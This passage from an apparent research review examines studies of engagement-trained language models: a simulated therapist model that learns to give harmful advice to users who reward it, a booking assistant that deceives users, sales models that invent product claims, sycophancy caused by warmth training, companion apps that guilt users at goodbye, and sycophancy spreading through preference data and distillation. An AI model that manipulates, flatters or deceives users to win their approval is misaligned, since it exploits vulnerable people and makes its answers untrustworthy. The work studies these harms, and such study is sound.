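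The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the therapist model had a private space to think before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The instructions pressed it hard to explain its motives, and its explanations may not reflect how it arrived at its replies.

### What simulated feedback can establish

Critics could object that the simulation was designed to produce manipulation. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected it, made the booking tool fail every time, and had users who took the risky action enjoy the result and give better ratings afterward. They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show what can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does, and that the 2% result means they don't have to assume most people give bad feedback. They also cite a separate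 study with human evaluators, in which preference training taught models to mislead the people judging their answers.

This reply is enough to defend the paper's claim. Some users surely reward being told what they want to hear, and nobody can mark down a response for a deception they haven't noticed. But the reply doesn't establish how large the problem is likely to be in real products. Every simulated conversation had a rating, and one in sixteen became a positive example, whereas Meta's users rarely left a heart. A large company has enough traffic to make up for infrequent ratings, but real ratings are also noisier because users give them for many different reasons.

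Commercial training also combines several rewards, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. A safety reward can directly lower the score of a harmful reply to a susceptible user. The safety examples that Williams and colleagues added imitate this poorly, because they concern other conversations and leave that reply's score unchanged. Screening is a closer comparison, and it helped more with open encouragement of harm than with subtle steering. The booking assistant's nudges are therefore a more worrying precedent for a commercial developer than the therapist's advice about drugs, which most safety classifiers would catch.

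### Winning buyers, voters and readers

Companies also train models to persuade on purpose, which risks teaching them to make things up. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two 8-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They instructed the models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

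The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or article, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using a different personal profile for each. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trained on the message that the majority preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each person thought of the two messages. El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content.

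The abstract pairs each gain in performance with a rise in bad behavior, but two of its three pairings combine results from different training runs:

| Result in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales +6.3%, deceptive marketing +14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
| Votes +4.9%, disinformation +22.3%, populist rhetoric +12.5% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
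| Engagement +7.5%, disinformation +188.6%, harmful encouragement +16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback |

The gains are also smaller than they sound, since a 6.3% sales gain means that simulated buyers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, compared with 50% in an even contest. The Llama model that achieved this misrepresented products 5.7% more often than the original. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation occurred in the text-feedback version, which won 55.9% of its contests.

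That 14.0% increase is from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the checks found misrepresentation in 2.54% of pitches from both the original and the trained model. The whole increase comes from the remaining check, so it could easily be noise.

The increase in disinformation on social media is better supported for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79% (from about 17 posts to 49), with little variation between checks. With the same training, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition for attention always breeds falsehood. Some of the errors also don't look like attempts to persuade. In one example, the trained model put the death toll from a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78, a difference unlikely to win over a reader.

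El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal profiles. On average, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales rose again, and disinformation in campaign statements didn't change. Encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Populist rhetoric need not be false, so the best-supported increase in dishonesty is a modest rise in exaggerated sales claims.

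Part of the gain carried over to people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), human participants said that the text-feedback Llama model's description would make them more likely to buy the product. They judged the descriptions without having the product, so an invented detail could only help. One trained model described a watch case as having a "soft and flexible silicone material," which the product listing didn't mention. A real customer might return the case, and El and Zou acknowledge that people who can check a claim may penalize fabrication.

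The win rates in these experiments measure persuasive skill, because the model had been asked to persuade. The false claims are closer to a measure of disposition, since the instructions forbade them, but the model made them when it was already selling something. These results make the missing accuracy check in Meta's AdLlama trial look more important, but they don't show whether a sales-trained model would mislead somebody who asked it an ordinary question.

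### From a warm tone to harmful agreement

A model's pleasant manner alone might cause harm, even if the model was never rewarded for deceiving people. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the fullest test of this. It is the published version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* and adds a model to the control experiments.

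Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and asked the models factual questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above that average.

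The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models are most likely to tell users they are right when those users are both unhappy and mistaken. Since the questions were factual and didn't call for agreement, this is a change in disposition, and it is sycophancy in the strict sense.

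To rule out other causes, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all their ability in mathematics and general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests as often as before. But Cheung and Yang found that warmth training made models easier to talk into harmful output, so the evidence on refusals is mixed. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect on accuracy.

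The experiment can't separate the effects of friendliness and validation, because the warm rewrites included validating language by design. A model that learns to say "you're right to feel that way" may also start saying "you're right." Training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, would show whether a warm tone is harmful without validation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest such examples as a remedy.

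It is uncertain whether Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, lost accuracy in the same way, because Meta used a different method and kept a reward for helpfulness. The results also fall short of manipulation, because the warm models were not rewarded when a sad user agreed with them. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, by contrast, learned which users would reward bad advice. Warmth training can cause some of the same harm to vulnerable people without targeting them.

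### Whether released assistants do this unprompted

Many persuasion studies, including Akbulut and colleagues' large trial, can't show whether a released assistant manipulates people on its own initiative, because they give the model the goal of influencing people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave the model a hidden incentive in four of its six experimental conditions and offered it three manipulative tactics at every turn, of which it could use one or none. The change in participants' beliefs therefore measures how skilled the model was at influencing them.

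Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, came closer to testing disposition. They used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six dark patterns, a term from research on websites and apps for designs that steer users against their own intentions. Three language models judged the replies. One pattern, which they call user retention, is cultivating a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of the relevant replies, with rates from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

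Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviors, so the 77% figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday use, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Comparing the patterns is still informative. Sycophancy appeared in only 13% of the relevant replies. Across the 14 models, those with higher rates of sycophancy tended to have higher rates of user-retention behavior, but not reliably (the correlation is about 0.58). For example, Claude 3 Opus was sycophantic 1% of the time but tried to befriend the user 84% of the time.

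The abstract of *DarkBench* also says that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". The test found a bias toward the developer's own brand in 29% of the relevant replies, and in 64% of GPT-4's. But the replies can't show that anyone designed the bias. A model might favor its developer because of a deliberate instruction, because its training text discussed that company more, or because annotators liked the answer.

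For current assistants, the best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested models released up to September 2026. Capability alone evidently doesn't remove the habits they checked for. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while Grok 4.7, which is less capable than either on general benchmarks, had the lowest failure rate. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the failure rate fell only from 65.1% at 4 billion parameters to 54.9% at 32 billion.

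One of the most common failures, at 63% across all the models, was a chatbot offering itself as a source of comfort or a replacement for human company when a user was distressed or having relationship trouble. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, presented itself as the only one who understood the user's work. That reply is a clear case of exploiting loneliness. But the category also includes milder offers of comfort, and Huang and colleagues say that a failed check indicates behavior linked to risk, not proven harm.

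They also tested 16 models on later turns of 229 real conversations, which they have kept private so that developers can't train on them. Every model tested in both settings failed at least one check more often in these conversations than on opening messages. Some of the increase is automatic, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. The conversations also included ChatGPT's original replies to earlier turns, so a model may have been continuing their style, as Nie and colleagues suspected with emoji.

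General assistants do flatter users and present themselves as companions without being asked. These tests provide much less evidence that they deceive ordinary users to win approval, as the booking assistant did. Such deception would rarely show up in a single reply to an opening message, because the assistant needs something to hide and a reason to hide it.

### Companion apps when the user tries to leave

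Companion apps have a clearer motive, because many of them earn more when people stay. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues found large differences between apps in how often they answered a goodbye with emotional manipulation:

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

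The often-quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Over all 1,200 farewells, the figure is 31%. The audit measures the disposition of each app as a whole, which on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai includes the popular characters the researchers talked to.

Chai had chosen replies to lengthen conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five commercial services. Irvine and colleagues described Chai's system in 2023, two years before the audit, so the system may have changed. Even so, the ranking is a reason not to infer how an app behaves at a goodbye from the fact that its maker once optimized for engagement. Flourish's clean record fits the view that commercial incentives matter, but Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways, so its record can't show which difference is responsible.

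De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers had written the reply to that goodbye in advance, so this experiment measures the effect of the message, not any model's disposition. On average, participants stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a polite farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

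People who kept chatting after a manipulative reply usually still meant to leave. The researchers read 250 of these conversations, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they were going. Many were being polite to the chatbot. Training that rewarded the number of messages sent would reward all of these replies, including the complaints. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such tactics.

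Some ways of holding a user's attention are gentler. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions ended each turn with another question and, when participants left, encouraged them to come back soon. One man's companion told him to enjoy his day at school and report back that night. A friend might say the same, and some users no doubt enjoy it. Such a message would count as an engagement hook under Huang and colleagues' rules, but calling it manipulation would require evidence that it works by deceiving users or exploiting a weakness.

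*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what a reward for long conversations might encourage. In chat logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest. They also continued longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The analysis adjusted for how far along the conversation was, but it can't show that such messages kept people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may both invite a declaration of love and stay longer.

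In either case, a reward model trained to predict conversation length would score romance and claims of sentience higher, as Meta's reward model did with goodbyes.

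## How reward models, preference data and model outputs are reused

A reward model that overrates farewells or declarations of love distorts the model its owner trains with it. The same bias can reach later models if a developer reuses the reward model, the comparisons it was trained on, or the replies it helped produce. This is the most literal kind of inheritance, because a component made for one model is used directly to train another.

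### Which reward models can move between products

A chatbot's reward model takes a prompt and a reply as text and returns a score, so a developer can use it to train almost any language model, including another company's. Many developers publish their reward models. The ranking model behind a news feed would be harder to reuse this way, because it usually relies on a user's history and on other people's reactions to an item, and a chatbot's new reply has no reactions yet. AdLlama's click model is easier to reuse because it scores the wording of an ad.

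In the commercial cases described so far, the reward model stayed with the product its owner built it for. Chai's filter scored Chai's replies, the click model trained AdLlama, and Meta used P[Love] as a reward for its own assistant and proposed it as a release gate. In none of these cases did a reward model from a recommender or advertising system train a general assistant, which would be the clearest evidence for this route. P[Love] comes nearest, because it turned a product signal into a reward for a general assistant. Chai released its labeled conversations, so any developer can use them to train a reward model that predicts what kept Chai's users talking.

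### Values that come with the base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and it may keep some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", using 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared the ranks of agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), with those of communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

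On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The Llama-based models' ten top-scoring answers still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

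Different preference data can't explain the whole gap between reward models built on Gemma and those built on Llama. One developer trained reward models on both with the same comparisons, and the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama version scored "Freedom" higher. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying language models give these words, before and after assistant training.

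They then trained their own reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical settings. When they used 77,000 comparisons from a public dataset called Skywork, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and needed roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many comparisons. A Llama and Gemma pair from another research group differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's language ability and may have preserved its values too.

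These experiments show that values can pass from a base model to a reward model and persist through training on a good deal of preference data. They don't show where the base models got those values, because Llama and Gemma differ in their web text, filtering and much else. A reward model that gives high scores to the word "love" also won't necessarily give high scores to flattery. To test the effect of engagement, researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a base model on popular posts and another on random posts, build a reward model from each using the same comparisons, and check whether the first reward model gives higher scores to flattering or teasing replies.

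If engagement optimization did leave a persuasive leaning in a base model, it could affect both the assistant and the reward model when a developer builds them from that base. In the exact solution of preference training, the final odds of one answer over another are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to the starting model. Suppose the base model is 1.5 times as likely to give a flattering answer as a plain one, the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.1 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The final odds are then $1.5 \times e$, or about four to one, in favor of the flattering answer.

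### Comparisons made from votes

Anthropic's early work used forum votes directly as training data for reward models, which it called preference models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the number of costly human comparisons needed by adding a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on a small set of those comparisons. This stage used 8.3 million pairs of texts that internet users had, in effect, already judged: 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million of Wikipedia passages from before and after someone reverted suspected vandalism.

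For a Stack Exchange answer with $u$ upvotes, the score was

$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 and one with 15 scores 4, while answers with 12 and 15 upvotes tie. Askell and colleagues paired only answers with different scores, so small differences in votes often produced no comparison. For Reddit, they took two comments in the same place in a thread and labeled the one with more upvotes as better. They used only forums they considered good, a list that included r/explainlikeimfive, r/askscience and r/relationship_advice.

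The extra stage helped large preference models learn later tasks, such as judging summaries, from fewer examples. Askell and colleagues got better results when they trained the model to match the winning text in each pair with the label "good" and the losing text with the label "bad", rather than to rank the two by votes. This raised accuracy on later tasks by about 5 points with 500 training pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model often has to "unlearn" a ranking based on votes when the next task ranks text differently.

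That finding bears on the survival condition because it suggests that later comparisons overwrite some of the voters' particular taste but preserve a more general ability to tell good text from bad. Some of the taste could remain, since Askell and colleagues measured accuracy and not style.

Anthropic reused the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where all the preference models were trained on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before learning from crowdworkers' comparisons. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its initial helpful assistants by the same process, presumably including the votes, and then trained harmless assistants from them. Public votes therefore have a documented path, through a reward model, to more than one generation of research assistants. This doesn't show that the votes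 changed how those assistants behaved, and forum votes are an unlikely source of flattery because most voters are not the person being addressed.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2025) also made similar data public in *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*, which took comparisons from the accumulated up- and downvotes on Reddit's question-and-answer forums, on topics ranging from baking to medical questions. A larger version, *SHP-2*, expanded the original 385,000 comparisons to 4.8 million and added data from Stack Exchange. Its creators intended it for training reward models and gave their own reward model, SteamSHP, as an example.

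It is unclear whether leading companies still train on votes. Lambert writes that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also reports that comparisons between answers from a model closely related to the one being trained work better than popular datasets that pool many models' answers, because each model has its own patterns. By that reasoning, old Reddit comments and old reward models are both poorly matched to a current assistant's replies.

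The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 is one of the few recent models with a public training recipe. Its preference stage uses 260,000 comparisons. In 250,000 of these, language models wrote the answers, and the labels are based on model size or on GPT-4.1's judgments. Replacing forum users with models removes one source of preferences shaped by engagement, but it adds the models' own tendencies to the data.

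### How a sycophantic model can pass on its sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested models for sycophancy. They challenged each model's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake.", and counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic. The sycophancy rate of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

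Half the comparisons came from delta learning, a shortcut that labels a large model's answer as better than a small model's without anyone judging either. The large model, Qwen3-32B, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these comparisons alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

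The mathematics of preference training suggests why. OLMo 3 used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If one model $C$ writes every chosen answer and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models would write $y$. Anything $C$ does more often than $R$ earns a positive reward, whether or not the developer wants it. Blank and colleagues approximated this reward for sycophancy by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates, which is about 3.1 for the Qwen pair. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, this number explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

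The comparisons did not appear to favor sycophancy. Only 11 of them involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed an assistant giving in to the user. Another model, used as a judge, found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's view. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the rejected answer about 89% of the time. Removing the 60,000 comparisons that a detection method linked most strongly to sycophancy didn't reduce it.

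Larger models in a family tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio also reflects a difference in size and ability. A student could be learning to resemble a larger model in general and becoming more sycophantic as a result. The outcome for a developer would be much the same, but the correlation would be weaker evidence about sycophancy as a separate trait. The students had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Blank and colleagues tested only factual questions.

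This study is the strongest evidence that one model's sycophancy can enter another through ordinary-looking training data. It doesn't examine how Qwen3-32B became sycophantic, so it doesn't connect that sycophancy to engagement. If a developer used an assistant trained on heart reactions to write the chosen answers, and a less sycophantic model to write the rejected ones, the assistant's sycophancy could pass to the new model in the same way.

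How much sycophancy increases depends on how the developer uses the answers. When Blank and colleagues trained a student simply to imitate the chosen answers, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO. Drawing both answers in each comparison from a varied pool of models also limited sycophancy. The official version of Tülu 3, another Allen Institute model, used such a pool, and its sycophancy fell slightly during preference training. Replacing those answers with the Qwen pair's, while keeping the prompts, more than doubled the model's sycophancy.

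### What correct answers can carry

Imitating another model's answers is a form of distillation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines distillation as training a compact student model to copy a more capable teacher model, either by matching the teacher's probabilities for each token or by learning from text the teacher wrote. Distillation is meant to transfer ability at low cost, but the teacher's answers may also partly reflect its disposition.

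Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether student models pick up a teacher model's attitude to risk from its answers to ordinary science and mathematics questions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people and another to avoid them, had both answer the same questions, and kept only the correct answers. They then trained students from three model families on one set of answers or the other. In the test, each student acted as an agent that had to choose between meeting an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm.

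A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 58.7% of the scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite 4.1, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The students had seen only correct solutions, with no discussion of safety. The effect was weaker with a teacher from Mistral, and almost absent when Granite was that teacher's student. It also did not extend consistently to refusing harmful requests.

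Much of the signal came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Many were ordinary words, such as "how" and "hold". Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect and sometimes added the rewriter's own leanings. Later preference training made the students more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those taught by the unmodified one.

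Tang and Yen did not test persuasion, and the contrast between their teachers was unusually sharp. A commercial assistant's preference for praise might transfer more weakly. Still, a developer can't assume that keeping only correct answers will prevent the teacher's disposition from being passed on.

### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

Traits can also pass through data that appears meaningless, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter gives a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collects its responses to unrelated requests. In the best-known version, the requests are to continue a list of numbers, and the experimenter discards any response that contains anything but numbers. A student model that trains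 on the remaining responses becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. A short derivation shows why sharing one helps. Let both start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $\Delta\theta$ to those weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\,\Delta\theta$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap with the teacher's change is

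$$\Delta\theta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input is a list of numbers. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because the same weight can have a different function in each model.

Later experiments found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, though it makes a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

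| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

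Some researchers consider the effect too fragile to matter much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect also depended on the standing instructions matching those used in training. One student model trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched and 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so the effect is not exclusive to LoRA as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence that it is fragile still stands.

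Animal preferences are also very different from a persuasive disposition. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to more complex traits, including a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, and again finds it sensitive to the setup. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report that 250 number sequences from a sycophantic GPT-2 model raised a student's sycophancy rate to about 94%. They scored replies with a small sentence-similarity model, which is a poor way to tell agreement from correction because "you're right" and "you're not right" look much alike, so the result needs a better test before anyone relies on it.

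Subliminal transfer is most plausible within a single company, where successive models may share a base. On-policy distillation, a newer method, could extend it to models with different bases. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on animal preferences between different models, with no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a base. Part of the explanation is that the teacher's probabilities can favor the word "bear" even where the text never mentions one. A flattering teacher could likewise favor "great question" at the start of a reply, even if the student never wrote it.

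### Whether chat logs carry an assistant's manner

Chat logs can pass on an assistant's style through their visible text, without a hidden channel. A model trained on a cheerful assistant's replies learns to produce the same exclamation marks and compliments. The warmth experiments described earlier suggest that some loss of accuracy can follow.

How often an assistant's manner passes on in this way depends on how developers use the logs. They might train on the logs as they are, select only the best replies, or keep only the users' questions and have a newer model answer them. The last option removes the old assistant's replies as training targets, but its style may remain in the earlier turns that the newer model reads. This may have happened with the emoji in Meta's character chatbots.

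Meta already has most of what a direct test would require: three versions of its assistant that differed only in the weight on heart reactions. If it trained identical copies of a fresh model on replies from each version, any difference between the copies would estimate $\Delta$, the effect of the engagement-shaped ingredient. Every version should answer the same prompts, because users may have different conversations with a warmer assistant. A second run on replies stripped of goodbyes, compliments and exclamation marks would show whether removing these visible habits eliminates the effect. Results from Blank and colleagues and from Tang and Yen suggest that it might not.

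## Company metrics, staff and launch decisions: the GPT-4o update

People at a company choose which chat logs to train on, how much weight to give users' reactions and which version to release. If they judge models by how often users come back, a persuasive habit could recur in successive models even when no dataset or reward model carries it forward. The best-documented example of such choices is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

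### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and gave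 no weights or measurements.

In preference training, changes that look harmless separately can add up. As an invented example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, that the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.30 below a plain one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.11. With the primary reward alone, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Each change then triples that figure, to 0.15, 0.45 and finally 1.35. An engineer who tested any one change alone would still see training reduce flattery, but all three together would increase it. Changes that aren't rewards, such as a memory feature, add up in the same way if they shift the odds of flattery.

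Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although, as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattery. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

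The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavior problems, even when A/B results looked good.

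OpenAI's account of overruling its own testers is credible because a company has little reason to invent that. Its causal claim about the thumbs ratings is weaker. OpenAI has access to its training records, but it changed several things at once and published no comparison that separates their effects.

### What employees told reporters

The most detailed outside account is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's (2025) New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

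Four employees said that A/B testers preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's explanation lists "usage patterns" as something its A/B tests measure but doesn't mention return visits as a reason for the launch, so the detail about return visits comes from the four employees.

The objection to HH came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT sound warmer, so its members were not opposed to a friendly chatbot. Prolonging conversations and flattering users are separate habits, and OpenAI's public explanation covers only the flattery.

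The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the investigation, attributes the launch to a wish to prioritize engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries make the narrower claim that OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' impressions. A manager might do that simply because an A/B test reflects many more people than a colleague's hunch does. Both accounts explain the same launch, but only The Decoder's implies that OpenAI wanted engagement more than good advice.

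The rollback did not remove the sycophancy problem. OpenAI returned to a March version called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't return to an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

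HH was in general use for about four days, and then GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The reporters describe people using ChatGPT for hours a day throughout the spring and summer, long after HH was withdrawn. Case reports can't establish how far any version of the model caused these crises, but HH alone could not account for months of such use.

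GG also complicates the explanation based on thumbs ratings. If OpenAI introduced that reward in April, it can't have made the March version sycophantic, though an older user signal might have.

In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe such a signal. People involved in training told them that much of GPT-4o's appeal came from head-to-head comparisons. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on data distilled from their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Before release, versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the released model, however, and one person who worked on it described its effect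 on daily users as "like a 'wow' bump" rather than a small statistical one. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates despite warnings from some colleagues.

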